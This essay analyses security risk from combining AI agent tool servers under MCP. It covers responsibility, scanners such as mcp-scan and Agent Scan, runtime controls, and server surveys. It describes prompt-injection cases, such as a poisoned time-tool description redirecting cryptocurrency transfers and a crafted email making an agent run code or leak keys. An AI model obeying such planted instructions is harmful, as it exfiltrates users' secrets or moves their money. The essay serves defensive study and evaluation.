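In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) objected that MCP leaves critical security decisions to end users, and said it was not reasonable to ask this of them. He also endorsed a design principle under which, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. He had written earlier that such designs help application developers but not people who combine tools themselves. That is true if the host leaves the designs out, but host makers are application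 developers too and could build the restriction in. His argument for user responsibility therefore seems to describe how hosts worked in 2025 more than a permanent limit.

Burgess holds the agent responsible, and through it the agent's maker or owner. He uses Promise Theory, which describes systems made of independent parts. Its basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another. From this he derives the Downstream Principle, that the receiver of something decides whether to accept it. The model proposes a tool call and the server returns a result, and the agent accepts or rejects each. Burgess concludes that the agent must protect the end user from harm, however bad the model's advice or the tool's answer.

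He identifies where every call can be stopped, but he is less clear about who is responsible for what happens there. He refers to the agent's designer, integrator and owner, who may be three different parties, and leaves the end user with final responsibility for using the whole chain. He also holds that someone who accepts a tool's terms takes on the risk of using it, apart from serious bugs. For a home user who owns the agent and clicked through the terms, responsibility therefore falls mainly on the user, which is roughly the situation Willison started from.

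The power to reject any tool result is also not enough, because the host needs a reason to reject a particular one. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, that nobody can be required to correct an output they cannot identify as wrong. They are writing about false statements by models, but the argument also applies to a user whose host displays a harmless-looking email request. They also find that researchers often call for human oversight without stating who reviews what, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system.

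This supports the view that responsibility should follow practical control, meaning the ability to recognise a danger and do something about it. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test also requires a party that can weigh the costs and then act. On this view, it is wrong to hold a server developer responsible for tools it cannot see, or an employee responsible for approving an action that the prompt did not explain.

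But if responsibility followed only the control a party has today, a platform operator could avoid a duty by staying ignorant, for example by never writing the code that counts labels. Calabresi and Hirschoff's wording is better because it concerns who is in the best position to find out, which includes a party that could easily find out but hasn't tried. The operator already has the list in its host, whereas a server developer would first have to persuade every host to disclose its other servers, which would create a privacy problem.

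### A home user, a small firm and a large firm

A home user might connect a web reader, a file reader and a mailbox on a laptop. Willison advises giving up one of the three, which works if the user has heard of the trifecta. Burgess would hold the user responsible as the agent's owner, and the maker responsible for the policies built into the agent. If responsibility follows control, most of the duty goes to the platform operator, whose host can detect the combination more easily than the user.

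A small accountancy practice has a harder problem, because its agent needs the whole trifecta to answer clients' email using their files. Following Willison's advice would mean not letting the agent send email, or at least having a person send each reply. Under Burgess's principle the practice is responsible as owner, though it had no say in how the host accepts or rejects calls. Dividing the duty by control suits it better, since the practice can say which folders are confidential and which addresses belong to clients, and the host can use that information to decide when to stop a message. Clients would bear much of the harm from a leak, so the practice's own caution may not be enough to protect them.

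For a large firm with a security team, the three positions differ little. Such a firm knows its data, reviews its servers, runs a gateway and perhaps builds its own host, which makes it both deployer and agent maker. Someone thinking of such a firm can easily conclude that deployers should assess their own combinations of tools.

That conclusion carries over poorly to the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a proper assessment, repeated whenever a server changes, costs 5,000 a year and halves the expected loss.

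| Deployer | Expected yearly loss | Saved by an assessment | Cost of the assessment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home user | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | −4,950 |
| Small firm | 3,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 | −3,500 |
| Large firm | 200,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | +95,000 |

The large firm would still gain if its assessment cost ten times as much. The other two would lose money by complying, even if they could find someone competent to do the work. Suppose a platform operator with a million home users spends 2 million a year on a cruder check that prevents only a tenth of the loss. The check costs 2 per user and saves 10.

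On these figures, it is not worth requiring every deployer to carry out a full assessment. Many of those who couldn't do one would probably sign a form saying they had. However, the number of employees is a poor basis for deciding who must do one. At these costs, an assessment pays for itself once the expected loss exceeds 10,000 a year, and the expected loss for a clinic with five staff and thousands of patient records could be well above that, particularly if it includes the patients' losses.

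Smaller deployers can still take some care. Shavell's deployer took care that cost 2, and comparable care for a home user might be answering one question from the host about which folders are private. A small firm can also limit what its agent can do. Darapaneni and colleagues express expected harm as the probability of failure multiplied by the value at risk, the agent's authority to act and the number of steps before someone notices. They present this formula as a way of thinking and haven't calibrated it, but it shows that a firm that can't estimate the probability can still reduce the expected harm by narrowing the agent's authority, for instance by letting it write only to existing clients.

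A small firm could be excused from assessing the risks and still have to compensate its clients. According to Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi counted the costs of spreading losses and administering the system as well as those of accidents and precautions. One bad leak could ruin the accountancy practice, while a platform operator could spread the same loss over millions of subscriptions. But if the operator had to bear every loss, the practice would have little reason to answer the host's questions truthfully. A workable compromise might be for the operator to pay when its host gave no warning, and for the practice to pay when it overrode a clear one. Warnings would then have to be rare enough for an accountant to take them seriously.

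## What scanners and runtime checks detect in tests

Warnings can be rare only if a program can tell dangerous sets of tools from harmless ones. Scanners try to do this by inspecting the installed servers before the agent starts. Runtime checks restrict what the agent or its servers can do while the agent runs. Researchers have tested both, but mostly on one server at a time.

### Toxic flow analysis, step by step

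The scanning method aimed most directly at combinations is toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs (2025) released in late July as a preview in its scanner, mcp-scan. The security company Snyk had announced its purchase of Invariant Labs a month earlier. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that leads from untrusted content through sensitive data to an outlet. Put together from the Invariant Labs announcement and Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the method works as follows:

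1. The scanner looks for hosts on the machine, such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, and lists the tools of every server installed in them.
2. It gives each tool properties, including how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could serve as an outlet.
3. It builds a flow graph, which is a map of the sequences in which the agent could call the tools.
4. It searches the graph for sequences that would break security, gives them a score and reports them to the user.

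For the key leak, the scanner would find a path from the search tool through the file reader to the mail tool, even before any attacker had written a post.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the problems mcp-scan can report, including two toxic flows. The data leak flow is the lethal trifecta, and the destructive flow combines untrusted content with a tool that does something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.

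The label rule can check for the same two sets. In an ordinary MCP session, the model can call any tool after any other, so the graph contains every sequence, and a leak is possible whenever all three kinds of tool are present. The graph would add information only if the host restricted the order of calls. Invariant Labs's definition of a data leak flow makes it unnecessary to consider every possible combination of tools, although Invariant Labs writes that a security check has to do so.

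According to the announcement, the method can use data recorded from running agents as well as the list of installed tools. The announcement doesn't include a formula for the scores, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

### What Agent Scan reports and what it sends to Snyk

Snyk's Agent Scan, the successor to mcp-scan, also covers skills, the packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. According to its documentation as of May 2026, it finds the agents, servers and skills on a machine and produces a report for the user. A company can also have it scan employees' machines regularly and collect the results centrally.

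Besides toxic flows, the issue list includes instructions hidden in a tool's description, descriptions that refer to a tool on another server, and descriptions that have changed. The check for references to other servers can expose a malicious server that tries to influence how agents use other servers' tools. It wouldn't flag the three servers involved in the key leak, because their developers had no such intention. The check for changes can catch a rug pull, but only at the next scan. One warning responds to single words such as "crucial" and "important", which many honest developers presumably use.

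Agent Scan sends the skills, agent applications, and tool names and descriptions it finds to Snyk for analysis. Snyk says it doesn't store the contents or results of tool calls. In an article about scanning skills, Snyk describes the engine as a mix of fixed rules and several language models acting as judges.

The list of what Agent Scan sends doesn't include the deployer's startup settings for a server, such as a limit on which folder a file reader can open. The scanner's label therefore probably reflects what the tool can do in general, and the deployer will get a warning even when a folder restriction has already made it unnecessary.

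To get a local server's tool list, Agent Scan has to start the server, which means running whatever command the configuration file contains. It shows the user each command first and never starts a server the user declines. This is sensible, but it leaves the scanner with no tool descriptions from a declined server. If a user declines an unfamiliar server and later connects it anyway, the report will have left out the server that most needed checking. Users can also whitelist a tool, which then appears in green even if the scanner detects a problem.

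A scanner built for MCP servers can also miss the tools that come with the host. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares several detectors, including a scanner that reads a server's tool list before the agent runs. The comparison leaves out 2,068 sessions in which the agent used built-in tools, because the scanner had no server to inspect. A coding agent often has built-in tools for reading files and web pages, so adding a single server that can send data out could complete the trifecta.

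### Tests on single servers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built the ten chains of tools, tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers in *When MCP Servers Attack*. They wrote a generator that assembles servers from harmful and harmless parts, and used it to make ten servers for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanners were mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that uses a language model to read a server's code and configuration. For a detection to count, AI-Infra-Guard had to identify the attack itself, while mcp-scan only had to mark the server or one of its tools as dangerous.

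mcp-scan flagged four of the 120, all of them servers with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard did much better, but its results depended on where the harmful part was. A resource in this table is data that a server offers for reading, and a prompt is a ready-made request that the user can select.

| Location of the harmful part | Servers AI-Infra-Guard detected, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Server name and description | 0 |
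| Launch settings | 8 |
| Start-up code | 10 |
| Tool description | 4 |
| Tool code | 7 |
| Tool output | 2 |
| Resource description | 0 |
| Resource code | 10 |
| Resource output | 7 |
| Prompt description | 5 |
| Prompt code | 10 |

That makes 63 of 110. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report that AI-Infra-Guard also performed weakly in the twelfth category, harmful prompt output. It found 37 of the 40 servers with harmful code but only 18 of the 60 whose harm lay in a description or an output. This is discouraging for combination risk, where the code is usually harmless and the attack arrives as text. The team also tested one sample server for most categories on real hosts. The sample that attacked through tool output succeeded in every trial, with every host and model tested.

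Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. At that rate, scanning 1,360 servers once would cost about $680 and take one machine about nine and a half days, so a registry could easily afford it. But the team found the results unstable because they rely on a language model.

In a September 2025 test, mcp-scan detected only four of 120 generated harmful servers, so a clean result from it was no reason to trust an unknown server. The test provides little evidence about toxic flow analysis, because each server was harmful by itself and the harm was often in code that mcp-scan doesn't read. It also doesn't measure later versions of Agent Scan.

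*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (March 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that offers static and dynamic analysis. The static analysis searches code and descriptions for suspicious patterns without running the code. The dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs and records which files, commands and network connections it uses. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static analysis detected only the two written in Python, because it didn't yet support JavaScript, while the dynamic analysis detected all nine.

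The dynamic scores are less impressive than the detection rate. Five of the JavaScript servers scored exactly 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from planted instructions to a misleading name and outdated software packages. The scores seem to reflect something the five servers had in common more than the flaw in each, so they don't help someone decide which of the five to fix first.

mcp-sec-audit detected 367 of the 491 poisoned tool descriptions in a public collection, or 74.7%. Its reported detection rate of 100% for samples with explicit indicators of a capability leaves out the 124 samples it missed, so 74.7% is the better guide to what a user could expect.

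Neither the test of 120 servers nor these tests of mcp-sec-audit included harmless servers, so a program that raised an alarm every time would have scored perfectly on all of them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) manually checked the 41 servers its scanner had flagged as vulnerable and found four false alarms.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a test of its scanner on 260 servers, some with known flaws and some without. The scanner traces how outside input could reach a dangerous command, then tries the attack on the running server. It raised no false alarms, and the flaws it missed were of types it doesn't model yet, such as injected database commands. An older scanner in the same test often treated ordinary access to files or processes as a sign of compromise. A scanner that checks combinations of tools can easily make the same mistake, because useful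 tools commonly have access to private data or a way to send data out.

### No test of combinations found

All these tests score servers one at a time. A search found no test that gave scanners both known dangerous and known safe combinations of servers, so toxic flow analysis has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate.

A test would need to measure both the share of dangerous sessions a scanner catches and the share of safe sessions it wrongly flags. If 50 of 1,000 sessions are dangerous, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of its warnings are then wrong, though its maker could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous sessions are fairly rare.

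The testers would also have to decide what counts as dangerous. They could start with the ten tool chains that Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran in Cursor. One chain never leaked, but it still had all three ingredients of the trifecta, so a scanner that goes by labels would probably flag all ten. Every flag would be correct if "dangerous" means that a leak is possible in principle, but one would be a false alarm if it means that an attack works in practice. Either definition can be useful, but a scanner's maker should have to state which one it used for its figures.

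*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an automated tester called ChainFuzzer examined 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Of the 365 flaws its makers confirmed, 302 needed more than one tool. Those flaws could supply the dangerous cases for a larger test, but someone would still have to collect the safe ones.

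Independent researchers would also need Snyk's cooperation to run Agent Scan on thousands of combinations, because Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard connection as abuse and blocks accounts that do it. Registries and other projects can ask Snyk for separate access.

### Refusing combinations by the sensitivity of their data

A scanner warns the user about a dangerous set of tools, but a runtime check can block it. Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft propose a runtime check called the Dynamic Security Control Compositor. It requires a written policy for every tool. The policy places the tool's data in one of four classes, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. It also records whether the tool can send data out, whether its data must stay inside the organisation, which parts of the network it may run in, how long a session may last, and which standard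 security controls apply.

When an agent asks for a set of tools, the compositor gives the whole session the highest class of any tool in it:

**C = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)**

If C is Confidential or higher and any tool can send data out, the compositor blocks the session. In the key leak, the file reader handles Confidential data and the mail tool sends data out, so the agent would not have started.

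This rule blocks an agent from combining private data with a way to send it out, whether or not the agent also reads text from strangers. This makes it stricter than Willison's trifecta, and it blocks many more tasks. For example, a user can't email a colleague a Confidential file, even if no attacker could reach the agent.

The other parts of the policy combine in a similar way. If any tool forbids sending data out, the prohibition covers the whole session. The session can run only in network zones that all its tools permit, so the compositor checks the full set of tools, not only pairs. For example, if three tools permit zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair has a zone in common, but all three do not. Adding a tool can tighten the restrictions but not loosen them, so a reviewer who has approved one set can concentrate on what the new tool changes.

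The compositor has two modes. Clearance mode, the default, also requires every tool to have clearance for the session's class. Taint mode drops this requirement but keeps the rule about outlets. Schneider and colleagues tested both modes on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, and counted how many combinations of policies the compositor refused.

| Combinations of policies | Total | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
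|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These are refusal rates, not detection rates. Nobody had marked which combinations were dangerous, so the number of false alarms can't be worked out from these rates. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on how the catalogue's policies fall into the four classes. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 refused pairs failed because their classes differed. One such pair joins a database query tool and a planning tool, neither of which can send anything out. The team says it was refused because the planning tool would handle Confidential data without the required access controls.

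The catalogue also shows how much the rules would restrict users. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so an agent that can send email could do little else. Of the 32 tools, 22 imitate those of a real coding agent, including file readers and web tools. The compositor would refuse a session with all 22 in both modes. The team suggests splitting such work into smaller sessions. That might be practical for a payroll department, but it would not suit a programmer who looks up documentation while editing code.

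The compositor also tracks the most sensitive data the agent has opened during a session. In one example, an agent reads public documents, queries salaries, and then tries to upload a file to a cloud service. The salary data is Confidential and must stay inside the organisation, so the compositor blocks the upload and ends the session. Tracking data could be more precise than judging tools, because an agent that opened only public files could still publish a summary.

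Schneider and colleagues illustrate this second stage with three scenarios but don't measure it, and the scenarios conflict with the first stage. In the salary example, the database tool is Confidential and the upload tool sends data out, so the rules for starting a session should have prevented the agent from receiving both. The same applies to their harmless example, in which an agent reads documents and posts a summary to the messaging service Slack. The second stage seems able to help only if the first is more lenient.

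The team argues that over-blocking is the better error, because a company can correct a policy that blocks honest work but can't retrieve leaked data. This is persuasive for a clinic's records. But the argument depends on people asking for a better policy when they run into a refusal, and a home user or a hurried employee may switch the check off instead. The team measured neither the delay the check causes nor the work of writing the policies. It proposes that developers write the policies for their own tools. Because developers tend to prefer permissive rules, a central security team would set minimum classes, but home users have no such team.

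### Confining each server to its own permissions

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts the servers instead of the session. Each server comes with a manifest, modeled on Android permissions, that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses within those capabilities. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a closed environment that contains only the approved folders and blocks connections to unapproved addresses.

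Language models can write most of the manifests. Bühler and colleagues generated them for 296 popular servers and sent 96 to the servers' developers for review. They report that 80.9% were correct, but this figure rests on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable, because 71 developers never replied and four discussions were still open. In a more detailed comparison with handwritten manifests for 48 servers, the generated ones agreed on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the 29 disagreements were missing capabilities, which could stop a server from working properly.

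Researchers ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections in AgentBound. It stopped eight and partly stopped a ninth. Those it stopped included a map server that secretly switched to another address. AgentBound had no effect on attacks that only used access the server was supposed to have.

One of the failures was the test's clearest attack across servers. The description of a time-telling tool contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which the agent made through a separate wallet server. Both servers stayed within their permissions. The time server touched nothing outside its container, and the wallet server made a transfer, which it was allowed to do.

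AgentBound could still have kept the keys from leaking if the user had approved only a folder that didn't contain them. If the user had approved the whole home directory, the file reader would have read the keys and the mail server would have sent them through its usual provider. The protection depends on narrow permissions for each server, which are easier to set for a tool that always contacts the same service than for a general web reader. A deployer also can't put a remote server in a container, because it runs on somebody else's computer.

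AgentBound adds little delay. In the team's measurements, a container added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each later operation. Generating the manifests, including a second set for comparison, cost $99.25. The team didn't test how often AgentBound interrupts legitimate work or how carefully users read its approval requests. In the security experiments, consent came from one tester, who knew the servers were malicious and so wasn't a typical user.

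### What a scanner maker could be held to

The tests justify relying on each kind of check for something different:

| Check | Reasonable to rely on it for | No basis for relying on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner that reads tool descriptions | A list of installed tools and a warning that a set could leak data | Proof that a set without a warning is safe |
| Scanner that analyses or runs code | Finding many dangerous flaws in one server | Judging how sound servers behave together |
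| Rules based on data classes | Keeping correctly classified data away from outlets | Telling a leak from an email the user wanted |
| Container for each server | Keeping a local server to approved files and addresses | Stopping misuse of approved access |

It is fair to expect a scanner maker to describe its product accurately. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, an e-book for managers, presents toxic flow analysis as a way to "prevent" the lethal trifecta. A manager who read it could reasonably believe that the company had bought something that blocks the trifecta. But a scan doesn't disconnect anything, and Snyk promises only a report in Agent Scan's documentation. Snyk's *Evo Agent Scan* page also carried the label "Experimental Preview" in March 2026, and Snyk still called the scan command "experimental" in later release notes. Snyk can fairly limit what customers expect by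 calling the product experimental, but that is hard to reconcile with advertising prevention.

The maker could also be required to state what each scan left out. A line such as "no toxic flows found in 9 of 11 servers; you declined two" would take almost no effort to produce and would counter the false reassurance of a partial scan. The statement should also list whitelisted tools and tools built into the host.

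Publishing error rates would take more work, because somebody would have to assemble the missing test of tool combinations. With those rates, a court or a customer could judge the quality of a scanner's labels and compare its maker's results with those of competitors.

A scanner's maker knows little about the customer's data, so making it pay for every leak the scanner failed to predict would be harder to justify than making it pay for a missed label it had the information to get right. If a tool's description says that it sends email to any address and the scanner doesn't treat it as an outlet, the error is the maker's. If the tool's developer hid the outlet in the code, Snyk could hardly have found it from the names and descriptions that Agent Scan sends.

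## What surveys of public servers show about dangerous combinations

A scanner's wrong labels matter more if the ingredients of the trifecta are common among public servers. In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues, who ran the ten chains of tools in Cursor, released a census of 1,360 servers and their 12,230 tools. It comes closer than the other surveys to measuring the risk of combining tools, because the team looked for all three ingredients and then tried the tools.

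### The census of 1,360 servers

PulseMCP supplied 784 of the servers, MCP Market 310 and Awesome MCP Servers 266. The team kept only servers started with npx or uvx, which download and run software packages. This let them launch the servers automatically, but it probably left out most servers that exist only on their operators' computers.

They sorted tools into three classes that match the capability labels: ingestion tools bring in outside text (U), collection tools read private data (P), and disclosure tools send text out (O). A tool can belong to several classes. The team assigned them in four steps:

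1. A language model read the descriptions and inputs of all of a server's tools together and proposed classes for each tool.
2. Three reviewers checked the proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage identified 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky.
3. A program typed requests into Cursor, each naming one tool to call. Where it could, the team set out marked text and fake secrets for the tools to fetch, read or send.
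4. A language model read the chat logs to see whether each tool had really done what its class implies, and the three reviewers checked its verdicts.

The last step confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread over 370 servers (27.2%).

| Class | Confirmed tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | 487 | 128 |
| Collection | 406 | 155 |
| Disclosure | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

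The detailed breakdown of servers adds up to 368 instead of 370, a discrepancy too small to matter. The last row matters most for combination risk. A reviewer who checked each server separately for a complete trifecta would have flagged only two of the 1,360. Nearly all the others would have to be combined with another server to complete the trifecta.

The fall from 5,666 tools to 1,062 is harder to interpret. A tool could fail the last step either because it was harmless or because it wouldn't run. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the team couldn't easily get, for instance because signing up required a credit card, and others needed a database or a desktop program. People who install a server for a service usually have an account with it, so 8.7% is probably too low for tools in real use. A cautious host that labels tools by their descriptions would get a figure nearer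 46%.

Language models did most of the sorting well, measured against the reviewers' decisions. In the first stage, 85.5% of the classes they assigned were right, and they found 98.0% of those they should have assigned. But the reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they judged its answer, which may have made them too ready to agree. Some odd labels also remained. The list of the riskiest servers shows one for the forum Hacker News as having nine disclosure tools and no ingestion tools, although the paper's discussion treats it as a source of outside text.

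### What a random choice of servers would contain

The census doesn't record which servers people use together. As a baseline, suppose they picked servers at random from the 1,360. The breakdown then gives the chance that a session contains all three ingredients:

| Servers connected | Chance of all three ingredients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

These chances are probably too low, because they count only confirmed tools and because people choose servers that complement one another. Outlets were most common among communication and email servers (37%), access to private data among development and testing servers (29%), and outside text among social media servers (28%). Picking one server at random from each of those categories would give someone the whole trifecta about 3% of the time, nearly three times as often as picking three at random from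 the whole list.

Popular servers also provide tools that can form dangerous combinations. The web reader and file reader in the chain that leaked eight times out of ten are both official MCP servers. The web reader had 23.4 million downloads, and the file reader appears in MCP's tutorial.

### The cost of labelling 10,000 servers

The census took 255 hours of machine time, plus 71 hours to check the proposed classes manually and 143 hours to check the test results manually. At the same rate, 10,000 servers would take 1,875 machine hours, which ten machines could finish in about eight days. Checking the classes would take 522 hours and checking the test results 1,051 hours, which together come to about 39 forty-hour weeks for one person.

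It is unclear whether the manual hours are the total for all three reviewers or the time each one spent. If they are the total, manually reviewing 10,000 servers would cost roughly $94,000 at an assumed $60 an hour, or about $9 per server. If each reviewer spent that long, the work would take about 4,700 hours and cost roughly $283,000, or about $28 per server. A large platform operator could easily pay either amount, but a volunteer-run registry might not be able to.

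A registry could cut the manual work by two-thirds if it checked only the proposed classes and skipped the test runs, but it would then have to rely on developers to describe their tools honestly.

Ten thousand servers is also a modest target now. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, gathered 78,302 candidate server projects from directories, package registries and code searches, some of which may not be servers.

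| Set of servers | Machine hours | Manual hours (lower reading) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,360, as in the census | 255 | 214 |
| 10,000 | 1,875 | 1,574 |
| 21,643, the official registry | 4,058 | 3,406 |
| 78,302, the candidate projects | 14,682 | 12,321 |

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a larger total of 368,754 marketplace records with valid code repositories. That figure would exaggerate the work of labeling servers, because marketplaces often list the same server and one set of labels would do for all its listings.

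Keeping labels current may be harder than making them. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry had changed their description, packages or web address between versions. In 40.6% of the 8,900, the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 4.2% moved a remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's host can tell a routine move from a takeover.

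Half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, an average of 18 each, so relabelling every tool at every version would take many times as much work as labelling each tool once. A registry should recheck only the tools whose definitions have changed, but the official registry doesn't store tool definitions, so its records don't show which ones changed. Adding definitions to the registry might save more labour than any improvement in scanners.

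### Where Pynt's 92% comes from

The most quoted figures on combination risk come from Pynt (2025), a company that sells security for APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another. Pynt put the risk at 9% for one MCP server, 36% for two and more than 50% for three. Its *State of MCP Security* gives 92% for ten.

For *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Golan Yosef and his colleagues at Pynt examined 281 popular set-ups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. They found that 72% had a sensitive capability, such as writing to disk, running code or calling a powerful API, and 13% took input from untrusted sources, such as email or scraped web pages. Pynt calls the 9% with both traits "high risk".

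The 92% figure describes whether a set of servers contains both traits, not how often anyone attacks such a set or how often an attack succeeds. Pynt's term "exploitation risk" can be misread as covering attacks, and VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* told readers that ten plugins create a 92% probability of exploitation. Pynt's condition is also looser than the lethal trifecta, because a session can meet it without any way to send data out.

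If each of ten servers had an independent 9% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was would be

**1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%**

Part of the gap to 92% is real, because the independent calculation counts only servers that have both traits themselves. A server that reads strangers' email can also combine with another that runs code, and counting those pairs raises the total.

It doesn't raise it far enough, though. If 72% of servers have a sensitive capability, 13% take untrusted input and 9% do both, then 28% lack the capability, 87% lack the input and 24% lack both. The chance that n random servers contain both traits between them is

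**1 − 0.28ⁿ − 0.87ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ**

For ten servers this gives 75%. The result is 92% only if the three percentages describe separate groups, with 72% having only the capability, 13% only the input, and another 9% both. Calculated that way, every result matches the published figure exactly, including the 71% for five servers in *MCP Poses Security Risks*. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a summary of the study, notes that Yosef didn't disclose his formula.

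| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Traits combined, 9% inside the other two groups | Traits combined, three separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

The match is too close to be an accident, so Pynt almost certainly calculated the figures for several servers from random sets. Its statement that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be at high risk" wrongly suggests that somebody inspected such systems. Either the company described its percentages wrongly, and 81% of set-ups really have a sensitive capability and 22% take untrusted input, or it counted the 9% twice and the figure for ten servers should be 75%.

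Pynt sells a product for finding risky combinations of tools and announced it in the same press release, so it gains from an alarming number. Its central point still holds after the correction, since even 75% is well above 61%. Pynt also describes working attacks, including one in which a crafted email led an agent to run code through a separate server. But it doesn't report how many attempts failed. Its first recommendation, to require the user's approval for every call, would also interrupt many of the attacks counted as possible in the percentages.

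Based on the tools that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in their census, ten randomly chosen servers would meet Pynt's looser condition 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the full trifecta. The two studies roughly agree on how many servers take in untrusted input (9% in the census and 13% in Pynt's stated figures) and differ mainly on how many have sensitive tools (18% and 72%). Zhao and colleagues counted a tool only after watching it read private data or send text out, while Pynt also counted capabilities such as writing to disk. The percentage for ten servers therefore depends mostly on the definition of a sensitive tool.

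### Failures without an attacker

Combining tools can also cause problems when nobody is attacking the agent. *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when it has them together. For example, an agent might be able to reach GitHub through a browser, a command line and an MCP server. If it switches branches in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and the agent may then edit the wrong version of the code.

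The researchers launched 1,470 servers from the registries Smithery and Docker MCP Hub and found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's. Thirty-two servers had a tool named `search`, nine had `send_message` and eight had `execute_command`. One of OpenAI's software kits stops with an error if two connected servers share a tool name, while Claude Code adds a prefix. A host without either safeguard might send a message meant for colleagues through a public channel.

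*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reports 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions across four registries. Most were demonstrations of attacks, but in five the developers had apparently just referred to other tools by name, without noticing that this could lead an agent to call the wrong one.

Other problems spread from one server to the rest of the session. One tool in Microsoft Research's survey returned 557,766 tokens on average, more than GPT-5 could hold in its context, which would leave no room for the other servers' output. Servers also returned errors without flagging them. Of 5,983 results with no error flag, a language model judged that 3,536 described an error. An agent that mistakes a failed lookup for a real answer can pass it on to the next tool.

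Like Pynt, the researchers examined servers one at a time and inferred what might happen when they were combined. They didn't run servers together to measure how often tasks failed, so the 775 clashes are only possible ones. They recommend formal namespaces in the protocol, automatic prefixes in hosts, and marketplace checks for incompatible servers across the whole catalogue. Host makers have a good commercial reason to add the prefixes, because users notice when an agent calls the wrong tool, though they may not notice when their keys have leaked.

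### Which servers people connect, and how often harm follows

The surveys from 2026 are much larger than the census, but they don't update its count of ingredients. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 15,452 server repositories and confirmed 118 unsafe data paths in 87 of them. Their survey covers paths that carry outside text to the model, which is how the leak of the keys began, but it traces data only within a single server. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) has the same limit, examining 10,655 servers for private data that escapes through a single server's code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which planted text makes an agent misuse legitimate tools.

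Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found none with obvious hidden instructions in a tool description. The scanner couldn't recognise disguised instructions, but the result suggests that openly malicious servers are rare in the official registry. If so, combinations of ordinary servers deserve a larger share of attention than they get. A server's stars on GitHub had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses the scanner found, so popularity didn't help users choose safer servers.

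No survey has yet measured which servers people connect together. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) estimates the use of 177,000 tools from downloads, but a download count doesn't show what else the user has installed. The best data for studying combinations come from Tounoussi and colleagues, who collected 9,200 entries from configuration files in public code projects and matched 5,975 of them to known servers. Each entry names a server that the project's developers had set up. Someone could label those servers and calculate how many projects have the whole trifecta. Tounoussi and colleagues suggest studying which servers appear together but don't report any results on this.

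Even that study would miss a lot. The files show what developers configured, not what an agent used, and nobody has checked how accurate the matches are. Home users and companies rarely publish their configurations, and the files don't list tools built into the host.

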